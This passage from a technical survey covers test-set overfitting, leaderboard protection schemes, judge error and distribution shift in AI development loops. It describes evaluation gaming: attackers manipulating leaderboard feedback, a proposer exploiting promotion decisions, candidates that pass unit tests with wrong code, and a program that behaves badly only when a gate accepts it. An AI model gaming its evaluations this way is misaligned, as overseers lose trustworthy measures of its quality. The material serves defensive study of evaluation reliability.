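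The proof adapts a technique for catching video pirates. A company streams a television series to many subscribers and gives each one a slightly different watermark. Some subscribers combine their copies and publish a pirated version. The company compares each pirated episode with the watermarks, identifies one of the culprits, cancels that subscription and continues until it has caught them all.

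In the proof, the culprits are the tasks in the holdout set, and the pirated episodes are the method's answers. The questioner knows the task distribution but not which tasks are in the set. Each question assigns a value to every possible task, and encryption lets the method read only the values for the tasks it holds. Its answers therefore reveal which tasks those are. After about n² questions, the questioner has identified nearly the whole set and can ask a question for which the set's average is far from the true average.

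The result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. It also requires tasks with many attributes, because a large enough sample of simple tasks would contain nearly every possible task. If the number of attributes is on the order of n², Steinke and Ullman need no cryptographic assumption, and their result holds even with unlimited computing power.

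These limits apply to methods that must answer every question accurately. Developers usually only need to know how good the best system is, or whether a new one beats it. The practical remedies rely on this difference.

### Thresholdout: noise and a budget

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a procedure called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to a training set, while the procedure guards the holdout set. It starts with a threshold T, such as four points, and a budget B. For each question, it does the following:

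1. Compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the two averages are close. The developer learns more about the holdout set only after overfitting the training data, and the budget limits how often this can happen. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in n, as long as well under n² of them are overfitted. Any other estimate could replace the training average, so a development loop could use the score on separate development tasks.

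Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, split into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier by voting. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout instead, it no longer overfitted to that set. It still found a good classifier when they made 20 of the attributes weakly predictive.

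This experiment used far looser settings than the proof, whose settings Dwork and colleagues say are not meant for direct use. Their theorem requires about 69 million holdout tasks to answer 1,000 questions with a budget of ten and keep the answers within five points of the truth with 95% probability.

### The Ladder: a new score only after a clear improvement

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It has one setting, a margin η. If a submission beats the best published score by more than η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the developer learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

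A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, or 20 times for a margin of five points. The whole history of feedback is therefore determined by which submissions set a record and what the records were. This leaves few enough histories that the formula for fixed questions can cover the submissions in all of them at once. A smaller margin gives a finer score but allows more histories, so the total error is roughly η + √(L/(ηn)), where L is a logarithmic term. The two parts are equal when η = (L/n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt's bound has this form:

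error of the best score ≤ a constant × (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k appears only inside a logarithm in the Ladder's error bound. The lower bounds for adaptive questions don't apply, because the Ladder gives no estimate for submissions that fail to set a record.

The majority-vote attack mostly fails against the Ladder because each record makes the next one harder to set. Of 1,000 random sheets, only about seven would set a record even if the Ladder required no minimum improvement. Hardt (2017) found a way around this for attackers who already know the answers to some easy questions. They answer those questions wrongly at first, then correct a few with each submission. The corrections keep each sheet's score close to the current record, so whether it sets a new one depends on its random answers to the other questions, and the attackers keep getting feedback. The proposer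 that Sun and colleagues built to exploit promotion decisions works the same way, but uses small real gains instead of easy questions.

Hardt proves that no method can beat the n^(−1/3) rate if the scores it publishes are close to the actual ones. The Shaky Ladder, a version of the Ladder with added noise, achieves n^(−0.4). To halve the error, developers would need eight times as many tasks with the Ladder, about 5.7 times as many with the Shaky Ladder, and four times as many if the questions were fixed in advance.

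Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This version is a rule of thumb without a proof, and Hardt notes that it reveals more than the original. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. It changed a few rankings in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant.

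The guarantee weakens if one participant controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to a team of AI agents that share their findings but have separate records on the same test set.

### One bit per submission

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the feedback further. In its version of the Ladder, an AI agent learns only whether its latest model beat the best so far. No margin is required, so a lead of one task counts as an improvement. The run ends after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first.

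The bound comes from counting, as with REUSE. Everything that the agent has learned from the test set by the time of its j-th improvement is contained in the positions of the improvements. The first submission always counts as one because there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions, which gives at most N = C(T−1, j−1) histories. Each history leads to one particular model, so the formula for fixed questions applies to all N of them. If δⱼ is the share of the error budget for the j-th improvement, the measured accuracy of that model is within

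εⱼ = √(ln(2N/δⱼ)/(2n))

of its true accuracy.

Bertran and colleagues give the example of 5,000 tasks, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and a total error budget of 5%. With the budget split evenly, the bound grows as follows:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
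| 7 | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

The error bound doubles as the number of histories rises 14-million-fold, because the bound depends on that number only through the square root of a logarithm. When answers are marked right or wrong and accuracy is far from 50%, a more exact calculation shrinks the bound by a factor of up to about two.

The bound applies to each record-holder's accuracy and doesn't show that every improvement was real. Based on the table, the fifth and seventh models' measured accuracies would have to differ by almost nine points for their intervals not to overlap. REUSE can detect smaller gains because it compares the two systems task by task.

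When a scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed on a holdout set, rejections reveal very little. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) explain why in *The Generic Holdout* with a thought experiment. Before using the holdout set, the scientist could pretend that every hypothesis will fail and list the ones they would test next. If the hypotheses do fail, the scientist tests exactly that list, so the failures have not affected which hypotheses they chose. The holdout set can therefore reject exponentially many false hypotheses, provided the scientist stops after a few have passed.

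With Thresholdout, by contrast, overfitted proposals use up the budget. That suits a careful analyst who rarely overfits. A scheme in which only successes use up the budget is better for an automated loop that makes hundreds of poor proposals and a few good ones.

### How tight the bounds are at realistic sizes

The bounds vary widely for a test set of ordinary size. The next table gives the largest error that each proof allows, with 95% confidence, for 5,000 tasks and 50 submissions:

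| What the developer learns | Largest error allowed by the proof |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end (all submissions fixed in advance) | 2.8 points |
| One bit per submission, at most seven improvements | 4.7 points |
| One bit per submission, any number of improvements | 6.1 points |
| The Ladder's published scores, with the best choice of margin | about 18.5 points |
| Exact total scores | 20.5 points |
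| Thresholdout's answers, even with a budget of one | no guarantee |

The 20.5-point upper bound for exact scores comes from the same kind of counting. Each total has 5,001 possible values, so there are 5,001⁴⁹ possible histories before the last submission. The majority-vote attack gains much less, about three points with 50 submissions, or four with weighted votes. The worst case for exact scores on yes/no questions is therefore between about four and 20.5 points.

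At this size, the Ladder's guarantee is hardly better than no protection, although the Ladder does weaken the basic attack. The guarantee helps more in long runs. After 700 submissions, the number of experiments in Karpathy's two-day run, the counting bound for exact scores would allow an error of about 77 points, while the Ladder's bound would allow about 20. The majority vote on exact scores would gain about 12 points over the same number of submissions.

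Of these remedies, only the one-bit bound has a proof that gives a useful number for a few thousand tasks. Its limit on improvements matters because, without it, the number of possible histories doubles with every submission.

### Why ordinary developers may overfit less

Developers don't build AI systems by submitting random answer sheets, and retests suggest that the worst case is uncommon. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, for example, covers over a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting.

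Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers already behave like the Ladder. If they use the test set only to check whether the latest system is well above the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they get the Ladder's protection without implementing it. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, mention a related result by Zrnic and Hardt, who derive better bounds for analysts who can't make full use of results from long ago. Human researchers may well have this limitation, but an AI agent with a complete log of its experiments could make full use of old results.

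Mania and colleagues' own explanation is that the systems people test are very similar. They compared 66 models on a version of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, with 50,000 test images. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When two systems succeed on nearly the same tasks, a sample that makes one look better than it is does the same for the other, so testing the second adds little risk of a new error.

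The usual calculation allows about 257,000 models to be tested with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. Taking the similarity between models into account multiplies this number by four. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to 100 million.

These numbers apply to models fixed in advance. When the developer chooses models adaptively, the calculation must include every model they might have submitted after any possible feedback. With exact scores on 50,000 images, there are 50,001 possible second submissions and 2.5 billion possible third ones, so even a guarantee for 100 million models covers only two rounds. If each round returns one bit of feedback, the same guarantee covers 26 rounds. Similarity between models therefore helps most when the feedback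 is already limited.

Having more possible answers per question makes a test set harder to overfit. On a test of n questions with m options each, a random answer sheet gets only about one question in m right, and a wrong answer rules out just one option. Feldman and colleagues prove that an attacker without prior knowledge needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to gain the same number of points as with two options, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with n/m. They leave open exactly how much overfitting is possible, which *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settles.

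ImageNet's 1,000 categories make its labels harder to guess, but a real attacker would start from a good model, which can narrow down the options for each image. Feldman and colleagues' best attack used a model this way and gained about three points with 5,000 submissions. With as many submissions, the simple majority vote would gain ten points on a yes/no test of the same size with random labels.

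An attacker can exploit total scores even on tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing code, where random guesses are never right, by choosing between systems instead of answers. Suppose that on a fraction d of the n tasks, exactly one of two versions of an agent succeeds. The attacker sends each task to one version or the other at random, records the total, and repeats this k times. A majority vote then picks a version for each task. If the versions behave the same way on every run, the false gain over their average score is about √(dk/n)/π. With 2,000 tasks, a 10% disagreement and 50 submissions, the false gain is 1.6 points. A developer who tries many neutral rules in a prompt and keeps the ones that raised the total is unintentionally doing something similar.

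Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but what comes out is often a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of model, an optimiser and a batch size. If a capable colleague could rebuild the system from a message of B tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the training data, then the rebuilt system is one of a limited number of possibilities. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap between its measured and true accuracy is at most

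√(((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

where δ is the error level. Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI agents and found that short prompts largely reproduced their results.

This bound gives only a weak guarantee. For a message of 16 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 tasks, it allows an error of 14 points. Bertran and colleagues say the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real messages use a small technical vocabulary. The bound also applies only to the system rebuilt from the message, not to the original. If the original prompt contains answers to particular test tasks, the rebuilt system could lose that advantage, because every memorised answer takes up space in the message.

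## How a verifier's errors pass through a valid test

The tests and feedback limits described so far do not check whether the verifier's marks are correct. If no task has leaked and a candidate passes a valid test, that is good evidence that the candidate earns more passing marks than the incumbent on the task distribution. Whether it also solves more tasks depends on how often the verifier wrongly passes or wrongly fails each system.

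### From true success to measured success

Let q be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let a be the verifier's false-accept rate, the chance that it passes a wrong answer, and b its false-reject rate, the chance that it fails a right one. Right answers that pass make up a share q(1 − b) of all tasks, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − q)a. The measured success rate is therefore

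m = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this formula for language models acting as judges. A judge overrates any system whose true solve rate is below a/(a + b) and underrates any system above that threshold. For a judge with a = 30% and b = 10%, the threshold is 75%.

If the error rates are the same for both systems, subtracting one score from the other gives

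measured gain = (1 − a − b) × true gain.

With this judge, a true gain of five points is measured as three. The measured gain has the same sign as the true gain as long as a + b is below 1, so a valid test on the judge's marks still rarely promotes a worse candidate. But the test is less sensitive. If the marks differ on the same share of tasks as before, detecting the smaller gain takes about 2.8 times as many tasks (1/0.6²).

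*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that a verifier can treat both systems alike on every task and still reverse the sign of the difference between their scores. This can happen when the verifier is better at telling right answers from wrong ones on some of the tasks where the systems differ than on others. Suppose the candidate gets 30 tasks right that the other system gets wrong, and on these a right answer is 30 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one. The other system gets 20 tasks right that the candidate gets wrong, and on these the gap is 80 points. The candidate's true lead is 10 tasks, but its expected lead in the verifier's marks is 30 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.8 = −7.

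### How a worse candidate wins

The verifier's error rates can also differ between systems. In this example, the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The candidate solves slightly fewer tasks than the incumbent, but its wrong answers pass three times as often, perhaps because it writes code that handles the cases in the unit tests and little else.

| System | Tasks truly solved | False-accept rate | Tasks passed with a wrong answer | Measured success |
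|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Candidate | 48% | 15% | 7.8% | 55.8% |

A true loss of two points appears as a gain of 3.3. More tasks make the mistake more likely, because a larger holdout set estimates the measured gain more precisely, and that gain really is positive. If the marks differ on 20% of tasks, a single test at the 5% level promotes this candidate about half the time with 500 tasks and about 95% of the time with 2,000. At the strict level from the round-10 example earlier, REUSE would nearly always reject it with 2,000 tasks and nearly always promote it with 10,000.

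This can happen without anyone intending it. Around these values, raising the false-accept rate by two percentage points adds as much to the measured score as truly solving one more task in a hundred, and a loop that promotes based on the score will accept either change.

Li's data show that error rates vary between versions of an agent. Li took 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on the same simple coding agent but with different models and settings, and gave their patches for 250 issues to three judge models. Li used the unit tests to determine which patches were wrong. All three judges accepted wrong patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same issues. The rank correlation between the rate of accepting wrong patches and the agents' success rates averaged 0.82. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) finds the same tendency on three programming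 benchmarks.

This pattern exaggerates real progress more often than it reverses it. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions under each of the three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons, and the judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average. In eight comparisons, the judge's marks were enough to establish an improvement but the unit test results were not. No statistically significant gain turned into a significant loss.

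In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Constant error rates would also produce this pattern, because a weak model gives the judge more wrong answers to accept. The paper's better evidence for unequal error rates is that the inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own family.

False rejects can also reverse a comparison. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9.0 points when scored on the final state of the shop's database. In Li's study, the judge GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o higher by 17.8 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The shop's policy told agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check ignores it. About a third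 of the judge's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. Part of what counted as the verifier's error therefore came from a stricter definition of success than the database check uses.

Close comparisons are the most vulnerable to a verifier's errors, which can easily outweigh a small true gain. A development loop mostly makes close comparisons. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used a judge model to rank 25 customer-service agents, and the ranking correlated at 0.94 with one based on outcome checks. But the judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs less than ten points apart (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with under 1% of wider pairs. Some of the reversals among close pairs must be sampling noise.

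### A margin that rules it out

A developer who cannot measure each candidate's false-accept rate may still be able to put a ceiling on it. Suppose the rate never exceeds A and the verifier has no false rejects. If the candidate's measured score is m′, its true success is at least (m′ − A)/(1 − A), the value when its rate is exactly A. The incumbent's true success is at most its measured score m, the value when none of its wrong answers pass. The candidate is certainly better if the lowest value for the candidate exceeds the highest for the incumbent, which rearranges to

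m′ − m > A(1 − m).

A candidate that adds nothing could still pass up to a share A of the tasks that the incumbent fails, so the margin is A × (1 − m), where m is the incumbent's pass rate. With m = 52.5% and A = 15%, the margin is 0.15 × 0.475, or 7.1 points, and the worse candidate's gain of 3.3 points falls short. If the incumbent passes 90% of tasks and A stays the same, the margin is 1.5 points.

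The required margin is smaller if the developer knows more about how the verifier treats the incumbent. In the example, it falls to 5.0 points if the verifier's false-accept rate for the incumbent is known to be 5%. False rejects increase the margin to 9.5 points if the verifier might reject up to 5% of the incumbent's right answers and its false-accept rate for the incumbent is again unknown.

The margin applies to average scores over the task distribution, so a test has to show that the gain exceeds the margin by more than chance would explain. The e-process can do this with a small change. Each task gets a value of 1 − A if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, −A if both fail and 0 if both pass. The average value is positive exactly when the gain exceeds the margin. With A = 15% and a stake of one half, E is multiplied by 1.425 when only the candidate passes, 0.5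 when only the incumbent passes and 0.925 when both fail. Tasks that both systems fail now count against the candidate, so a smaller stake works better when there are many of them.

The weak point is A, which has to hold for every future candidate, including those a loop picked for their high scores. A ceiling estimated from past systems may not hold for all of them.

### Why rare successes are mostly false

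Even a low false-accept rate causes trouble when right answers are rare. The share of passing answers that are wrong is

(1 − q)a / m.

If a system answers 1% of tasks correctly (q = 1%), and the verifier passes 2% of wrong answers (a = 2%) and rejects no right ones (b = 0), then out of 10,000 answers, all 100 right ones pass, and so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About two passes in three are wrong. When the system solves half the tasks, about one pass in 50 is wrong with the same verifier.

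Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked this on mathematics problems by asking human experts to re-mark answers that had passed an automatic verifier. The experts found that 28% of the passing answers were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two judge models marked only 24% and 13% of that last group wrong, so using a model to check the verifier would have missed many of these errors.

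Trying again doesn't help beyond a point. If a system makes N attempts at a task and submits one of the passing answers at random, Iyengar's formula for the chance that it submits a right answer is, in the present notation,

[q(1 − b)/m] × [1 − (1 − m)ᴺ].

Suppose 1% of attempts are right (q) and the verifier passes 2% of wrong ones (a). In 100 attempts, at least one passes 95% of the time. The attempts include a right answer 63% of the time, but the system submits one only 32% of the time, and more attempts can raise that to at most 34%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) similarly concluded for unit tests that resampling cannot lower the probability of a false accept, so false accepts limit accuracy however many attempts are made.

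Adding judges can increase the share of wrong answers accepted, because judges share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Suppose each judge accepts right answers 90% of the time, half of the wrong answers 60% of the time, and the other half never. One judge then has a false-accept rate of 30%. A majority vote of very many judges accepts every right answer, but it also accepts every wrong answer in the first half, so the false-accept rate rises to 50%. For a system that is right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75% to 67%.

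In a promotion test, the candidate's wins come from tasks that the incumbent failed. These tasks tend to be harder, so false accepts usually make up a larger share of the candidate's wins than of all its passes.

### Correcting the score with hand-labelled answers

If a and b are known, solving the first formula for q removes the bias:

q = (m − a)/(1 − a − b).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To apply it to a model judge, people label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the judge marks the same answers. The share of wrong answers the judge passes is the estimate of a, and the share of right answers it fails is the estimate of b.

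The correction adds uncertainty. With n test tasks, n₀ labelled wrong answers and n₁ labelled right ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − q)² · a(1 − a)/n₀ + q² · b(1 − b)/n₁] / (1 − a − b)².

If the judge with a = 30% and b = 10% grades a system that solves half the tasks, and its error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy is about plus or minus nine points, even with an unlimited number of test tasks. Narrowing it to plus or minus two points would take about 4,000 labels in total.

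It may then be better to label test answers by hand and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues find that, if a and b are equal, the judge helps only when both are below about 15% and the system being tested is of middling accuracy. None of the seven judge models they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, was accurate enough. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts a test's pass mark for the uncertainty from the labelled sample, so the test keeps its stated error level when certifying a single model.

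All this requires that the error rates measured on the labelled answers hold for the system under test. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is right. A loop that keeps changing the system can easily break that assumption. In the worked example, correcting the candidate's 55.8% with the incumbent's false-accept rate of 5% gives 53.5%. The true loss of two points then looks like a gain of 3.5 points, slightly larger than the apparent gain before the correction.

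Li proves that the remaining error is δ/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the verifier's error rates on the incumbent and δ is the part of the measured gain that comes from the change in error rates. In the example, δ is 5.2 points. If the verifier is accurate, a + b is small and the remaining error is close to δ. If a + b is 75%, the remaining error is about 21 points.

In Li's comparisons of coding agents, correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates made the score less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. Sampling noise accounts for some of this increase. The correction also increased the error for simulated judges with constant error rates, but only by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7.

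The correction can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign and an interval that excludes zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions where one was truly 4.8 points better. Two judges put the better model 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting with one set of error rates for both models increased that deficit to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the intervals included zero, but they ran from about −64 points to at least +35.

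Another method, prediction-powered inference, averages the hand labels and uses the judge's marks only to adjust that average. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method got the sign right but estimated the gain at 13 to 15 points.

The dependable option is to label both systems' answers to the same random sample of tasks. In simulated audits of 80 tasks from Li's data, labels alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's marks narrowed it to 14.2, so they saved very little labelling. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that a correction moved its estimate in the right direction but left the interval too wide for the corrected estimate to replace direct ratings. Auditing every candidate on 80 tasks in a loop of 700 experiments would take 56,000 labels for the candidates' answers alone.

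### Wrappers that limit one kind of error

Some methods add a statistical guarantee to the verifier itself, often with an e-process. These methods make decisions about single answers or runs, so they affect a promotion test through a and b, and the effect depends on which of the two they limit.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent while it works. A verifier scores each step, and the method raises an alarm once the scores look more like those of failed runs than successful ones. It tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, so its guarantee limits how often it flags a successful run, which corresponds to b. Setting a threshold that limits this rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 labelled successful runs.

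This guarantee does not limit false accepts. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the monitor flags 25 of the successes and 300 of the failures. Its false alarm rate is within the 5% limit, yet 200 of the 675 unflagged runs, or about 30%, are failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The threshold would then be set using labelled failures, and a candidate that fails in new ways would require new labelled failures.

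*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers a system that revises an answer until it decides to release it. A wrapper around the system compares each verifier score with the scores of a pool of wrong answers that scored unusually well. A score that is high even compared with theirs counts as evidence. An e-process accumulates this evidence over the revisions, and the system releases its answer when the total reaches 1/α. The guarantee covers tasks the system cannot reliably solve, and limits the chance of any release on them to α.

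Cho and Sun say that users care most about the share of released answers that are wrong, which is hard to control directly. They derive a bound that links this share to α, the maximum rate at which the system releases answers on tasks it cannot solve. Suppose the system cannot solve half the tasks, α is 5%, and it releases an answer on 60% of the others. Then up to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.3), or 7.7%, of its releases are on tasks it cannot solve. If 10% of its releases on the other tasks are also wrong, the overall share of wrong releases can reach 17%.

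The guarantee depends on the pool being hard enough. If a revised generator produces wrong answers that score higher than those in the pool, the test overstates the evidence, so Cho and Sun advise rebuilding the pool after such changes.

### A score that rises while quality falls

Errors that favour the candidate can also accumulate over a whole run. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if candidates may be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept all true improvements and nothing else. Their counterexample is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A time limit on the evaluation prevents this, because running the gate takes longer than the limit allows.

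But a time limit introduces false rejects, since slow right answers count as failures. Moser and colleagues use this to construct a series of updates that raises the measured score while the program solves fewer tasks. The first program solves all 200 tasks, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another that was still timing out. After 100 updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 100, while the true score has fallen from 200 to 100. In the notation used above, a stays at zero, q falls from 100% to 50%, and b falls from 100% to zero.

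A paired test doesn't prevent this. Suppose each update speeds up eight tasks enough to pass and breaks eight others that were already timing out. The broken tasks count as ties because both versions fail them, so the candidate has eight wins and no losses, which is enough for PACE to promote it. Twelve such updates would raise the measured score to 96 and lower the true score to 104.

The construction proves that such a run is possible but gives no estimate of how often one occurs. It also assumes that slow answers are useful, whereas the measured score is the right one for users who need an answer within the time limit. For other users, Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, so that slow answers count and the loss becomes visible.

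## When the tasks in use differ from the tasks in the test set

Even with a perfect verifier and no exposed items, a valid test supports a conclusion only about the kind of tasks in the holdout set. For example, developers might test a coding agent on short bug fixes while its users mostly ask for large rewrites, and a change that makes the agent better at bug fixes can make it worse at rewrites.

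### What "better" refers to

A claim that the candidate is better can refer to the listed tasks, to the distribution they came from, or to the tasks met in use. Each claim needs different support:

| The claim is about | Support for it | What a developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The listed tasks | BranchCert's verdict, or simply running both systems on every task | The candidate has the higher total on this list |
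| The task distribution | PACE for one candidate, REUSE for a whole run | The candidate would do better on average on new tasks drawn the same way |
| The tasks met in use | One of the guarantees above plus a limit on the shift, or a sample of real tasks | The candidate will do better at its job |

Extending a result from a list of tasks to a wider distribution requires that the tasks be sampled at random from that distribution. Sun and colleagues met this requirement in their experiment by splitting one dataset at random, and ZayxShawn took the tasks for auditing promotions from the same datasets as the tasks for deciding them. Neither experiment shows what happens when the tasks in use differ from those in the test set.

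Many benchmarks are not random samples from any actual population of tasks. Designers look for tasks with checkable answers, discard flawed ones and adjust the difficulty so that systems neither pass nor fail everything. The issues in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, come from 12 open-source Python projects. The population behind such a benchmark is hypothetical, something like "all the tasks these designers might have chosen". Even repeating the original procedure may not reproduce that population. When researchers repeated ImageNet's procedure to collect new test images, models scored lower on them.

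Tasks written by a program can be a true random sample of what the program generates, but the designers still choose the program. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) used six generators of arithmetic and geometry problems, with the difficulty set so that its starting prompt scored between 15% and 60% on each. A gain on fresh problems from these generators is real, but it is measured on an equal mix of six problem types that the designers chose.

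### How a real gain becomes a loss

Suppose a candidate gains 5 points on easy tasks and loses 10 points on hard ones. If 80% of the holdout tasks are easy, its true improvement on the task distribution is

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2 points.

If users bring easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, it is

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 points.

The gain disappears once more than a third of the tasks are hard. A larger holdout set with the same mix doesn't help, because it only strengthens the evidence for the two-point gain on that mix. With 10,000 tasks and systems that differ on 10% of them, REUSE could certify this gain in round 10 of the earlier example.

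Hamm and Zhang observed an edit of this kind, which raised a prompt's average score over the six problem types from 39% to 61% but lowered its geometry score from 29% to 8%. The other five types must have gained about 31 points on average. The edit would therefore lower the average score for any user whose tasks were more than about 60% geometry, if the rest were divided equally among the other five types. Hamm and Zhang chose problem types that conflict, so such edits are probably rarer elsewhere.

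### How much shift a certified gain can survive

The total variation distance measures how far apart two task distributions P and Q are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|,

where the sum runs over all tasks t. It is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Going from 80% easy tasks to 50% means replacing 30% of them, so the distance is 0.3.

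When scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing one task with another changes a system's score by at most 1. The system's average score therefore changes by at most TV, as Cai and colleagues prove. An improvement is the candidate's average minus the incumbent's. The candidate's average could fall while the incumbent's rises, so the improvement can change by at most 2 × TV.

A certified gain of 3 points is guaranteed to remain a gain only if the distance between the test tasks and the tasks in use is below 1.5%. In the worst case, the shift replaces tasks that only the candidate solves with tasks that only the incumbent solves. Each replacement reduces the candidate's lead by two tasks, so replacing 1.5% of the tasks eliminates the 3-point lead.

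Most shifts do less damage than this, and a developer who knows the improvement on each group of tasks can calculate a smaller limit. In the example, the improvement ranges from −10 to +5 points, a spread of 15. Multiplying the spread by the distance of 0.3 gives a limit of 4.5 points, which equals the drop from +2 to −2.5.

Showing that a distance is small takes a lot of data. Cai and colleagues sort tasks into m groups and compare the groups' frequencies in n test tasks and n tasks from use. With probability at least 1 − β, the error of the estimated distance between the two sets of frequencies is at most

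√(m/n) + √(2 ln(2/β)/n).

For ten groups, 1,000 tasks from each source and 95% confidence, this comes to 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 154,000 tasks from each source. The tasks need no grading, but the method assumes that each system has the same expected score on every task in a group. If the expected scores differ, the developer has to add the largest difference within a group to the bound.

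### Certificates that failed on unseen groups

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested how often such shifts break a statistical certificate. They studied classifiers, not self-improving agents. Each classifier answers only when its risk score is below a threshold, which the developer sets using labelled calibration data. The certificate guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the error rate on answered inputs stays within a set limit.

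Their main simulation had six groups of inputs, which differed in how often errors occurred and how well the risk score detected them. Random splits put all six groups in both the calibration and the test data. Grouped splits used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing. Zhou and Wang ran 100 trials of each. These are the results for thresholds based on an exact binomial bound, which may exceed the budget in up to 10% of trials:

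| Error budget | Over budget, random splits | Over budget, unseen groups | Over budget, unseen groups with the strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Thresholds based on a betting bound, a relative of the e-process, also failed in 9% to 29% of trials on unseen groups. The same bounds worked under random splits, so the change of groups caused the failures.

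In tests on real data, the effect depended on the type of detector. For detectors of faulty machine sounds with a 40% budget, moving to unseen machine types raised the certificate's failure rate from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of four scoring methods. For detectors of AI-generated images, the rate rose to at most 6%, still within the allowance. A few hard groups caused most of the failures. With one of the sound detectors, the certificate failed in 63% of the trials that had valves among the unseen machines and in none of the others.

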